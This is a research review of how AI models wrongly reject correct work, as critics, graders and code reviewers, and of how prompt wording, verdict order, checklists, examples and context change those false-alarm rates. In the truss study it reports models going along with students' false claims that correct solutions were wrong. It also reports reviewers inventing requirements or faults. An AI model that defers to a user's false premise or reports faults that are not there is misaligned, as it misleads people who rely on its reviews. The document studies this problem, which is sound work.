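Models often accept false premises about facts. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model, by presenting the same falsehoods in five ways. The model went along with 18 when the prompt took them for granted, but with only one to four under each of the other framings. In 25 of the 29 errors that the method could examine, the correct answer was still detectable in the model's internal activity.

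*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models are also less likely to correct a false premise when it is part of a routine task request. One of its test prompts asks for a discussion of the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, although GPT-4 was released in 2023. A request to list a program's faults is similar in form, because the task makes sense only if the program has faults.

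Reasoning before answering doesn't remove the problem. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged when the question strongly presupposed them. The researchers read 240 responses in which two models had supported a false claim, and in 57% the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. It then usually made small errors as it gathered supporting evidence, which led to a confident wrong conclusion. A reviewer that starts from "there is a bug here" could build a case for an imaginary bug in the same way, but these experiments did not involve reviewing.

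*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct solutions to 200 engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in some bridges. Each solution came with a message from a student who insisted it was wrong, said that friends, a professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and asked, "Where's the mistake?"

The models judged students' correct solutions wrong in 538 of 2,600 cases, or 21%, but the rate varied widely by model. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5% of the solutions, GPT-6 Astra 96.5%, and GLM-5.3-Flash 46.5%. Inability to solve the problems doesn't fully explain the rejections. On problems that each model had solved correctly itself, Gemini 4 Argon still rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50.0%.

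The premise seems to have more influence when the model can't check the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 184 of the 200 problems. It rejected about 47 of the correct solutions to those 184, and about 12 of the correct solutions to the 16 it didn't solve. *BrokenMath* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematical proofs, where most models accepted false premises substantially more often on problems they had failed to solve.

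The truss experiment has no neutral condition in which the student asks whether the same correct work is right, so some of the rejections might have happened anyway. Besides its premise, the message pressures the model not to approve the work and offers apparent evidence, since a professor and an answer key are usually right. The 21% therefore can't be attributed to the premise alone.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai et al., 2026) provides a better control because it kept the code fixed and changed the task from verifying compliance with security guidelines to identifying potential violations. All eight models wrongly flagged more safe code when asked to identify violations. They also caught more of the vulnerable code, so the wording made them more likely to flag code in general but no better at distinguishing safe code from vulnerable code. In this and similar experiments,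 models that changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable often couldn't identify the actual vulnerability.

Even so, a request for criticism doesn't always produce many false findings. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* included tests on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers with no planted errors. Some of the models received only a one-sentence request to write a journal referee's report. Excluding two small specialised reviewers, fewer than 9% of each system's objections to the astrophysics papers were clearly false, and six of nine systems stayed below 10% on the machine-learning papers. Language models judged many of the objections, after a first pass had removed tentative ones, so the true rates may be higher. Real papers also usually contain faults of their own, so the premise that there were faults to find was probably true for many of these papers, whereas it was false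 for every truss solution.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) had five older models check 15 correct database queries. One model called 47% of them defective, while two accepted them all. With so few queries, the differences were not statistically significant.

### Guessing at what the reviewer can't see

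Many findings about code depend on something outside the code under review. A model that sees only the earlier `mean` function, for instance, has to guess whether the rest of the program ever passes it an empty list and what the author meant the function to do.

If such guesses cause false alarms, the false findings should often concern callers, settings or intentions that the prompt leaves out, and supplying the missing information should reduce them. Two of CriticGPT's published critiques fit the first prediction. One reviews a function that opens only files inside a permitted folder. CriticGPT correctly flagged a security hole in the folder check, but it also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, on the grounds that some users might need to write to them. The request contained nothing about writing. In the other, the task was to encrypt "a given string", and CriticGPT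 flagged the code for not handling input that wasn't a string.

In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a model gave wrong feedback on statistics exam answers 30 times because it assumed the wrong scale for a variable. It seems to have guessed the scale, but it might instead have read the questions carelessly, since it also failed to use values that some of them supplied.

The evidence on whether more information helps is indirect. SKEPTHICAL, built by the team behind *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, retrieves the papers that a manuscript cites and runs code to check its numbers. Of its objections to the machine-learning papers, 4.0% were clearly false, compared with 11.5% to 22.7% for single models with similar instructions but without these tools. But SKEPTHICAL also combines models from three companies, which could explain part of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly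 better, at 3.5%, with a one-sentence prompt and no tools. Single models with that prompt raised almost no objections to mathematics or numbers, so they had fewer chances to be wrong about them.

Access to information also helps only if the model uses it. In the same study, the programming agent Claude Code could download cited papers, but according to its logs, it never did so during the astrophysics reviews.

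Missing information can't be the whole explanation. In that study, objections to mathematics were the least reliable kind. Among the leading systems, 30% of these objections were false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of objections on general matters. Much of what a reader needs to check an equation is usually on the page, even though papers skip steps in their derivations.

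### Reporting the usual fault

Some faults are so common that a reviewer can name them without looking closely. Programs often fail to check their input, reveal too much in error messages, or catch every kind of error with one general instruction. A model's training text contains many complaints about such faults. If the model repeats these complaints because they are common, its false findings should cluster around them, and it should object more often to correct work that looks unusual.

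CriticGPT's review of the file function contains two complaints of this kind: that printing an error message could expose sensitive details, and that catching every type of error could lead to "security risks". Both are reasonable general warnings about programming, but the review doesn't show how either would cause harm in this function. McAleese and colleagues present the review as an example of the model finding a real vulnerability but overstating the severity of other issues.

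Some evidence suggests that a critic learns which faults are common. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT came to omit many types of error that were rarer among the bugs its contractors had inserted. The same learning might also lead a critic to report common faults that aren't there, but the researchers did not test this.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, suggest a related mechanism. They repeatedly asked two small models to fix C++ programs, many of them already correct. When the models could rewrite the whole program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a correct program in 16.5% of passes and Qwen2.5-7B in 9.9%. When they had to repair only the most important bug by replacing one block of code, the rates were 29.3% and 42.4%. The researchers hypothesize that a model has one preferred way to write a given program, and can switch to it in a full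 rewrite. They think that when the model has to work within someone else's correct code, it mistakes differences from its preferred version for bugs. But the two prompts also differ in other ways. For example, asking for the most important bug presupposes that there is one, although the models could answer that there was none.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity on programs it confidently called buggy with its activity on those it confidently called bug-free, and used the difference to adjust the model as it worked. Pushing its activity towards "bug-free" stopped it from editing at all, so it left every correct program intact but repaired no faulty ones. This suggests that the false repairs involve an internal judgement that the code is buggy, and don't come only from following the instruction. The experiment doesn't show whether the unfamiliar code, the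 request itself or something else triggers that judgement.

The results on the truss problems are a further hint that familiarity matters. Most models confirmed correct solutions more often when the problem came from a textbook than when the researchers had written it, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the gap was 19.1 percentage points. Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that models may defend familiar material more firmly, but they did not check which problems were in the models' training data. A direct test would need pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, one conventional and one unusual, and a neutral question about each.

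## What happens when the prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix

A bare "no" doesn't help a programmer much, so review prompts often also ask for an explanation and a corrected version. Jin and Chen found that models reviewing short programs rejected more correct code, in some cases far more, when the prompt asked for these additions. Farrag repeated the experiment with newer models and found a much smaller effect, much of which came from programs that were labelled correct but had real faults.

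Both studies vary only the requested output. The requirement and the program stay the same, and the prompt adds no criteria, examples or surrounding code.

### Three prompts for the same program

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) first gave three models only correct programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the programs when asked for a verdict alone and 89.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Because every program was correct, this experiment couldn't show whether a higher rejection rate also meant catching more bugs.

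The extended 2026 study therefore pairs each correct program with a buggy one. It has 164 pairs from HumanEval, 533 from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) and 40 from QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms with known bugs. Jin and Chen gave the programs one at a time to five models, using the verdict-only prompt, an explanation prompt and the explain-and-fix prompt. The explanation prompt asks for a verdict and then a short account of why the code does or doesn't meet the requirement. The explain-and-fix prompt has three numbered steps, and the first also tells the model to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints.

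The verdict comes first in all three prompts. The explanation prompt requires an explanation whatever the verdict, but the explain-and-fix prompt requires nothing more after a "yes".

These are the results on HumanEval:

| Model | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation | False rejection, explain and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, explain and fix |
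|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Under the explain-and-fix prompt, GPT-4o caught the 4 buggy programs it had previously accepted, but it also rejected 120 correct programs, up from 43.

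The explain-and-fix prompt had a higher false rejection rate than the verdict-only prompt in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.8 to 52.0 percentage points. Gemini's rate rose relatively little, by 5 to 9 points. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the false rejection rate rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while the false acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

Asking only for an explanation had no consistent effect. False rejection rose in 8 of the 15 combinations, fell in 6 and stayed the same in one. Mistral's rate fell on all three benchmarks, with the largest drop on MBPP, from 60.9% to 47.8%. However, it also accepted more buggy programs on two of the three, so part of the improvement was leniency. Moving from the explanation prompt to the explain-and-fix prompt raised false rejection more consistently, in 12 combinations. The three exceptions all involved Llama, whose rate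 was already above 85% on every benchmark.

The longer prompts sometimes increased one kind of error without reducing the other. On QuixBugs, Llama's false rejections rose from 52.5% to 77.5% under the explain-and-fix prompt, and its false acceptances rose slightly, from 27.5% to 30.0%.

The smaller differences in this study are not reliable. Jin and Chen tried only one wording of each prompt, and they report two sets of results for the explain-and-fix prompt, one in the main comparison and one as the starting point for a filter that tests proposed fixes. Claude's false-rejection rate on HumanEval is 36.0% in the first set and 46.0% in the second. Gemini's is 34.1% in the first and 25.0% in the second. In the second set, Gemini's rate is also below its verdict-only rate on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o's rise on HumanEval is far too large to be explained by this variation, since its rate is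 73.2% in the first set and 70.7% in the second.

### The reasons models gave for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main reason. Four reasons account for 87.2% of them. The invented examples below use the `mean` function from the start of the report, corrected to meet its requirement.

| Reason | Share | Example of such a claim about a correct `mean` |
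|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The function doesn't calculate the average properly. |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The function should report an error if the list contains text. |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The loop stops before the last number. |
| Misread requirement | 11.7% | The function should return 0 for a list with one number. |

The logic-error category covers broad claims that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step. Jin and Chen note that these claims often don't include an input on which the program would fail. A programmer therefore has to work out what the supposed failure is before checking it.

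Complaints about speed and readability made up only a small share, whereas many of the extra comments in open lists of code review findings were minor or vague. This is probably because the prompt asks whether the program meets a written requirement, so an objection has to be about meeting it. To reject a correct program under this instruction, a model has to misdescribe the program or the requirement.

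The percentages are less reliable than the number of explanations suggests. Judging by the rejection rates, about three quarters of the explanations concern MBPP, whose 533 pairs contain many repeated programs. The percentages also depend on every program labelled correct actually being correct. Because the verdict-only prompt produces no explanations, there is no way to tell whether the longer prompts changed the reasons for rejection or only made rejections more frequent.

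### The same prompts with newer models

In November 2026, Farrag gave Jin and Chen's prompts and programs to six current models from different companies. He added Java translations of the HumanEval programs and removed programs whose labels failed an audit. Before the main run, he set five percentage points as the smallest increase in false rejection that would justify switching prompts.

| Model | False rejection, verdict only | With explanation | Explain and fix | Rise from first to last, in points |
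|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% | 6.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% | 8.3 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 3.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 7.8 |
| All six | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% | 5.4 |

(The last column uses only programs for which a model gave a readable verdict under both prompts, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the rates.)

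Models rejected more programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag compared 2,537 pairs of verdicts on the same program by the same model. In 158 pairs, the model accepted the program when asked for a verdict alone and rejected it when asked to explain and fix. In 22 it did the reverse. Models also changed their verdict in 2.6% of the cases where Farrag happened to send the same request twice, but such random changes should go about equally often in each direction, so they probably don't explain the imbalance.

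It is less clear whether the effect is large enough to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the average rise is 4.0 to 6.7 points, which includes Farrag's threshold of five. The explanation accounts for 3.4 points of the rise, and moving to the explain-and-fix prompt adds another 1.9.

The longer prompt barely changed the share of buggy programs the models accepted, which was 1.0% when they were asked only for a verdict and 0.8% when they were also asked for an explanation and a fix. The models already caught nearly all of these bugs with the shorter prompt, which left little room for improvement. The longer prompt might help more with bugs that are harder to see.

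Jin and Chen's average rise was 18.8 points. To see whether the audit explained the gap, Farrag also scored his models on the original Python programs by the original method. False rejection again rose by 5.4 points, from 14.9% to 20.3%. So something other than the scoring explains the gap, and newer models are the obvious candidate. But the sampling settings, the system prompt and the way he accessed the models also changed, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

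The two studies agree much better in relative terms. The explain-and-fix prompt multiplied false rejections by 1.45 in the original and by 1.37 in the replication under the same scoring. If the multiplier stays about the same, the prompt will add fewer false rejections as models get better at recognising correct code. This holds at best on average, because the audited rates of individual models imply multipliers from 1.1 for GPT-6 Luna to 2.7 for GLM 5.3 Flash.

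Farrag later tested stronger versions of two of the models. False rejections rose by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5. They rose by 2.1 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, both stronger models also rejected fewer correct programs overall than their weaker counterparts. These results fit the idea that the effect shrinks as models improve, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule.

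### Faults in the answer key

The published tests for the MBPP benchmark never ran their checks, so 252 buggy programs passed. When Farrag ran the checks, all 252 failed, as did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct programs.

The 533 pairs also cover only 91 requirements, each with one correct program that appears about six times on average. If a model wrongly rejects one of these programs, that mistake can count about six times. The repetition also multiplies labeling errors. Eight of the "correct" MBPP programs failed stronger tests, and they appear in 46 pairs.

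Of the 528 distinct buggy programs in MBPP, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation. But the explain-and-fix prompt tells models to ignore indentation. In 28 cases, correcting the indentation produced a program with no known fault, so a model that followed the instruction and accepted the program would have been marked wrong.

Farrag removed programs that failed their tests or that no test could assess, and counted repeated programs once. The 5.4-point figure is based on the remaining 424 programs counted as correct and 612 counted as buggy. The 424 still include the 79 programs whose faults the tests had missed. One of these was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. For 7 it returned 6, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which 7 does not divide. The benchmark's own example is also wrong, because it gives 4 as the answer for 5, and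 the factorial of 4 is 24, which 5 does not divide. Other faults appeared only in the Java translations, where whole numbers can overflow and remainders of negative numbers behave differently than in Python.

With these programs removed and a few wrongly excluded ones restored, false rejection was 3.7% for the verdict-only prompt and 5.9% for the explain-and-fix prompt. The average rise fell to 2.2 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 3.2), below Farrag's threshold. Some of the 79 faults are debatable because 29 programs fail only at the limits of what a number type can hold. If those count as correct, the rise is 3.7 points.

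Subtracting Farrag's corrected totals from the earlier ones gives a rough estimate that the models rejected about 40% of the 79 faulty programs when asked for a verdict and about 60% when asked to explain and fix. So roughly two thirds of the extra rejections that had looked like false alarms were of programs with real faults. On this estimate, the longer prompt helped the models notice subtle bugs. The planted bugs didn't show this benefit because they were too easy to find.

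This estimate probably makes the longer prompt look better than it is, because Farrag searched for hidden faults mainly in programs that models had rejected under that prompt. Jin and Chen's false-rejection rates probably also count some justified rejections as false, but label errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise as large as GPT-4o's.

### Differences between models

The choice of model can matter far more than the choice between these prompts. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. Most of the bugs were real mistakes that models had made when trying to write the designs. The prompt asked for a verdict, a confidence score and a short reason, in that order, and told the model not to repair anything, so it was closest to Jin and Chen's explanation prompt.

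The share of correct designs that a model wrongly rejected ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. False acceptance varied much less. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, and Llama 3.3 70B accepted 26.3%. In total, the models made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances. More expensive models were not always safer, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4% of the correct designs and GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%.

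A false-rejection rate doesn't carry over from one kind of work to another, even for the same model. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate was 1.8% on the Verilog designs but 16.3% on Farrag's audited programs with the explanation prompt. Some of the rejections counted in the 16.3% were right, because those programs had hidden faults, and the prompts also differed. We therefore can't conclude from these rates that Haiku is better at hardware than at Python.

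Mahmud found some of the same reasons for false rejection as Jin and Chen. Models invented requirements about timing or how a circuit should reset. They also misapplied the rules of Verilog and objected to legal features of its newer version, SystemVerilog. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, rejected a correct multiplier on the grounds that a number would be cut to four bits, although the language's rules extend it to eight. Only one design counted as correct was rejected by all 12 models, and in that case they had read the specification properly but the reference design didn't match it.

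### Whether the explanation names the real fault

An explanation is worth some extra false alarms only if it helps when the program is faulty. Farrag had other models compare the explanations for correctly rejected programs with the planted bugs, and they judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the bug. No human checked these judgements, but the judging models passed a set of trial cases that included explanations attributing the fault to a correct line of the same program.

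Jin and Chen's earlier figures look much worse, but they come from a stricter and odder test. When their models correctly rejected a program, the explanation matched the official category of the bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. A model could point to the right line and still be marked wrong for describing the bug as missing logic when the benchmark called it a wrong value. The explanations described the consequences of the bug correctly more than 90% of the time.

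On the Verilog designs, 94% of the explanations for correct rejections named the real defect, but weaker reviewers did worse. Llama 3.3 rejected 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41% of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design with a faulty reset, but both objected to a legal SystemVerilog construct and neither mentioned the reset. A model that rejects most of the work it reviews will catch many bugs by accident, and if the prompt asks only for a verdict, there is no way to notice this.

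### Why later steps might change an earlier verdict

A language model chooses each word based on the prompt and what it has already written. In Jin and Chen's prompts, the verdict comes before the explanation and the fix. If a model doesn't reason before it answers, as GPT-4o doesn't, only the instruction to write an explanation could have influenced the verdict, not the explanation itself. None of these experiments directly tested how that instruction changes the verdict, so we can only infer it.

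Jin and Chen suggest that asking a model to justify and repair code biases it towards assuming defects. This would resemble the effect of requests that presuppose a fault, since a step headed "Fix" implies that something may need fixing. They also point out that a longer prompt may signal a different standard of review, such as good practice instead of correctness alone. The 14.1% of explanations that invented a requirement fit that idea, but complaints about style and speed were rare, which counts against it.

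Another possibility is that the two answers lead to unequal amounts of work. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, "yes" ends the task, while "no" leads to an explanation and a new program. If training has rewarded models for thorough and helpful answers, they may lean towards the verdict that lets them write one. (A model trained to be brief might lean the other way.)

Unequal work can't be the whole explanation. The explanation prompt asks for the same work after either verdict, yet it accounts for 32 of the 47 points by which GPT-4o's false rejections rose on HumanEval, and for 3.4 of Farrag's 5.4 points. Unequal work could explain more for a model such as Mistral, whose false rejections fell when it had to explain and rose only when the prompt also asked for a fix. But that prompt introduces both the unequal work and the word "fix", so their effects can't be separated in these results.

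Mahmud came closer to isolating the cause. He took three models that answer quickly and reject many correct designs, and varied two things separately: whether the reason came before or after the verdict, and whether the prompt told the model to trace the circuit step by step in its reason. These are the false-rejection rates:

| Model | Verdict first, short reason | Verdict first, step-by-step reason | Short reason first | Step-by-step reason first |
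|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 61.4% | 33.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 58.8% | 23.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 27.2% | 15.8% |

Telling the models to write a longer explanation after the verdict had no clear effect. False rejections rose a little for two models and fell for the third. This counts against the idea that announcing any further work makes a model stricter. It only partly tests Jin and Chen's result, because the baseline prompt already asked for a short reason and none of the prompts asked for a fix.

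Putting the reason before the verdict reduced false rejections for all three models, and adding the step-by-step instruction reduced them further. Part of the reduction came from two of the models becoming more lenient. False acceptances rose from 1.8% to 8.8% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.6% to 14.0% for GPT-4.1 mini, but stayed at 3.5% for Gemma. Overall accuracy still improved by 11 to 16 points. The problem therefore seems to lie more in asking for the explanation after the verdict, when it can no longer help the model decide, than in asking for one at all.

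A few explanations show this directly. Among 2,736 verdict-first answers on the Verilog designs, Mahmud found 15 in which the model worked through the logic and concluded the opposite of its verdict. For instance, GPT-4.1 mini called a correct design buggy, then wrote that its initial assessment was wrong. The models got all 15 right when the reason came first.

Jin and Chen found contradictions too, using GPT-4o to compare each verdict with its explanation. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected the program and then described it as correct. Gemini mostly did the reverse, accepting a program and then describing a fault. These cases suggest that a model can give a verdict that doesn't follow from any analysis of the program, but they are uncommon. They make up roughly one in twenty of GPT-4o's rejections, so it usually gave an argument for its false alarms.

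The 2025 version of Jin and Chen's study also tested two prompts that didn't ask for a fix and put the analysis first. One told the model to list what the requirement demands and check each item, and the other told it to describe the required behaviour and the program's actual behaviour and then compare them. In 14 of 18 comparisons, these prompts led to fewer false rejections than the verdict-only prompt. With the second prompt, GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 14.6%. But GPT-4o did worse on MBPP with the first prompt, and because the study included no buggy programs, it couldn't show how much of the improvement came from the models simply being more lenient.

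Putting the reason first doesn't help on every task. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two small models judge whether medical and scientific answers met given criteria. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate arrangement in five of eight settings. Writing the critique first made these models less likely to say that a criterion was met, whereas giving reasons first made the Verilog reviewers more lenient. One explanation the researchers offer is that a weak model may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. The labels used to measure accuracy came from a vote by three stronger models, so this evidence is weaker than a test result.

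Many current models reason at length before the visible answer begins. Such a model can look for a fault, draft its explanation and even sketch a fix before it writes "NO", so a verdict that comes first in the answer may still follow the reasoning. For the five models in Mahmud's study that reasoned this way, combining the step-by-step instruction with a reason placed before the verdict changed accuracy by −1.3 to +3.1 points.

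Farrag ran five of his models with their default reasoning settings and Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort, so these models may also have done some hidden analysis before giving their verdicts. If so, the request for an explanation and a fix could have made them search harder and find more faults, both real and imaginary. That would fit the estimate that rejections rose by about 20 points on programs with hidden faults and by 2 points on sound ones. GPT-4o had no opportunity for such analysis, and its much larger rise may have a different cause.

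An experiment could separate these explanations by changing which verdict leads to more work. One prompt might ask for a detailed justification only after a "yes", while another might ask for an improved version of the program whatever the verdict. Running both with and without hidden reasoning would show whether the instruction affects the verdict directly or by changing how the model searches for faults.

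A team that wants explanations can first ask for the verdict alone, then send a second request for an explanation and a fix only if the model rejects the program. The second request can't affect the verdict because it isn't in the prompt when the model gives it. Farrag proposes this arrangement but did not test it, and it would lose any help that the longer prompt provides in finding subtle faults.

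## What a longer prompt adds: criteria, examples, context and repeated passes

Asking for an explanation and a fix lengthens a prompt by requesting more output. A prompt also grows when the user adds criteria, worked examples, or more of the material surrounding the artifact. Users can also have the model review the same artifact several times and pool the findings, which adds to the total length without making any one prompt longer. These additions affect false alarms in different ways.

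### More criteria

Every criterion gives the reviewer another chance to object. Suppose a sound artifact meets all *k* criteria on a list, and the reviewer wrongly judges each one unmet with probability *a*. It gets any one criterion right with probability 1 − *a*. If its mistakes on different criteria are independent, it gets all of them right with probability (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

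$$1-(1-a)^k$$

If *a* is 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6% with five criteria and 33.2% with twenty. To keep that chance below 5% with twenty criteria, *a* would have to be about 0.26% or lower.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that misreads one line of a program may fail the program on three criteria. The chance of a false alarm would stay at 2% for a list of any length if the mistakes always occurred together, and would be 40% with twenty criteria if they never did. The average number of false findings is *ka* in every case, or 0.4 per sound artifact with twenty criteria.

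The formula also assumes that *a* stays the same as the list grows, which may not be true when one prompt contains all the criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had models judge whether work met written requirements that human annotators had already marked as met or unmet. The models judged research reports, averaging about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and full records of coding agents' sessions, averaging about 49,000. When a request contained four or five requirements instead of one, all six models were less accurate on the coding sessions, often by ten points or more. On the research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions.

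The accuracy score gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements, so it doesn't show whether the longer lists caused more false alarms, more missed faults or both. The test also used only a fifth of the benchmark. If that sample kept the overall proportions, it contained about 30 unmet requirements for coding sessions, so a few changed verdicts could move a score by several points.

Peng and colleagues also examined the models' mistakes and found that some occurred because the models added conditions to a requirement, such as particular wording. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 often treated a requirement as compulsory when it was optional or when the situation it covered had never arisen. This could be a problem for long, general checklists, because many of their items won't apply to a given piece of work.

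*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares sending a whole marking scheme in one request with sending one criterion at a time. The verdicts differed in 24.3% of cases for the model Luna, 11.6% for Gemini and 22.6% for DeepSeek. Much of this is randomness. Repeating the whole-scheme request for a subset of the cases changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts. But on that subset the two methods disagreed more, on average, than the repeated requests did, so combining the criteria seems to make some difference. These figures count changes in both directions, so they don't show whether false alarms became more common.

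An older study shows more directly what a checklist does to a model's findings. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs*, tested six models available by May 2024 on 534 source files, in each of which a human reviewer had found a security defect. They tried five prompts:

- a basic request to find security defects
- the same request with the name of the project
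- a request to use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses, as a reference
- a request that listed ten broad CWE categories
- a two-step prompt that first had the model write the surrounding code that it couldn't see

The researchers checked whether each answer identified the known defect at least partly, reported only other defects that they couldn't confirm, or gave no useful information, for example by reporting nothing. These are GPT-4's results for three of the prompts, with the unconfirmed share calculated by subtracting the other two:

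| Prompt | Python: known defect identified | Python: only unconfirmed defects | C/C++: known defect identified | C/C++: only unconfirmed defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 9% | 29% | 8% | 37% |
| Use CWE as a reference | 8% | 45% | 9% | 46% |
| Ten CWE categories listed | 15% | 41% | 12% | 49% |

With the ten categories, GPT-4 identified the known defect in more files, but the share of answers that reported only unconfirmed defects rose by more than twice as many percentage points. Some of those defects may have been real. Every file had a known defect, so the study can't show how often the list would have caused false alarms on sound code. But the results are consistent with each category encouraging the model to find something to put under it. In one answer, GPT-4 filled the error handling category with a general concern about error handling throughout the code, without a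 specific location.

But a checklist doesn't always produce more findings. When given the ten categories, GPT-3.5 identified the known defect in only 0.3% of the Python files, down from 2.7%, and 97% of its answers contained nothing useful.

### Worked examples

A user can also show the model what a good review looks like. Duan and colleagues tested this with Gemini Pro Vision by asking it to criticise one marked region of an app screen. Each example in the prompt showed a region of another screen and a comment on it from their dataset. Three raters, two of whom co-wrote the paper, scored Gemini's comments on six screens from 0 (invalid) to 1 (valid).

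| Examples in the prompt | Comments | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0.24 |
| Four that looked similar to the marked region | 20 | 0.36 |
| Eight that looked similar to the marked region | 11 | 0.44 |
| Eight chosen at random | 9 | 0.31 |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 11 good comments among the 45 written without examples, and about 5 among the 11 written with eight similar examples. The examples therefore removed most of the bad comments, but also more than half of the good ones.

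Gemini may partly have been copying the length of the examples, since each one paired a region with a single comment. This fits the results for the random examples, which shortened the list as much as the similar ones did but improved its quality less.

In the separate test with six design experts, the version with eight examples produced 14 comments on whole screens, with an average score of 0.48, compared with 29 averaging 0.31 without examples. The same multiplication gives a fall in the total from about 9 points to about 7, so this version lost less of the useful criticism. But its prompt also added coordinates along the edge of the screenshot to help Gemini mark the right area, and the marking affected the score, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement in the average. The experts preferred the shorter set of comments 67% of the time. Two said Gemini had made too many assumptions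 without the examples, although another sometimes preferred the longer set because it was more thorough.

All the region examples came from parts of a screen that had drawn criticism. Such examples could teach a model that every review should contain a fault. Duan and colleagues' test can't show whether they do, because it had no fault-free examples and the regions Gemini reviewed had also drawn criticism. A model that always reported one fault would do well on that test, even though it would be wrong whenever the work was sound.

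The concern is reasonable, since Zhan and colleagues made models more likely to alter correct programs by training them only on buggy ones and rewarding repairs. But a few examples in a prompt influence a model much less than training does. A direct test would replace some of the examples with sound screens marked "no problems", keep the total the same, and measure both false alarms on sound screens and recall on flawed ones.

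### More surrounding material

Some false alarms come from guesses about code that the model can't see, so showing it more code should help. Crupi and colleagues tried this with a much longer prompt that contained the pull request's title and description, every changed file and the files it imports. For 24 of the 179 pull requests, the changed files alone exceeded ChatGPT's input limit, so the comparison uses the other 155.

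With the larger prompt, ChatGPT approved 56% of the pull requests without comment, up from 4%, although people had found something to improve in all of them. The number of ChatGPT comments that matched no comment from a person fell from 1,189 to 384. Of the unmatched comments the researchers could judge, the share that was meaningful fell from 43% to 31%, and the share that was wrong or irrelevant rose from 25% to 48%.

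Those shares suggest that the extra code caused false alarms, but the estimated numbers per pull request give a different picture:

| Unmatched comments per pull request | Original prompt | Larger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong or irrelevant | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Too general | 2.1 | 0.5 |

ChatGPT made fewer false or irrelevant comments with the larger prompt, but it lost a far greater share of the useful ones. (The estimates assume that the comments the researchers sampled were representative, and leaving out the 24 largest pull requests may have lowered the second column.)

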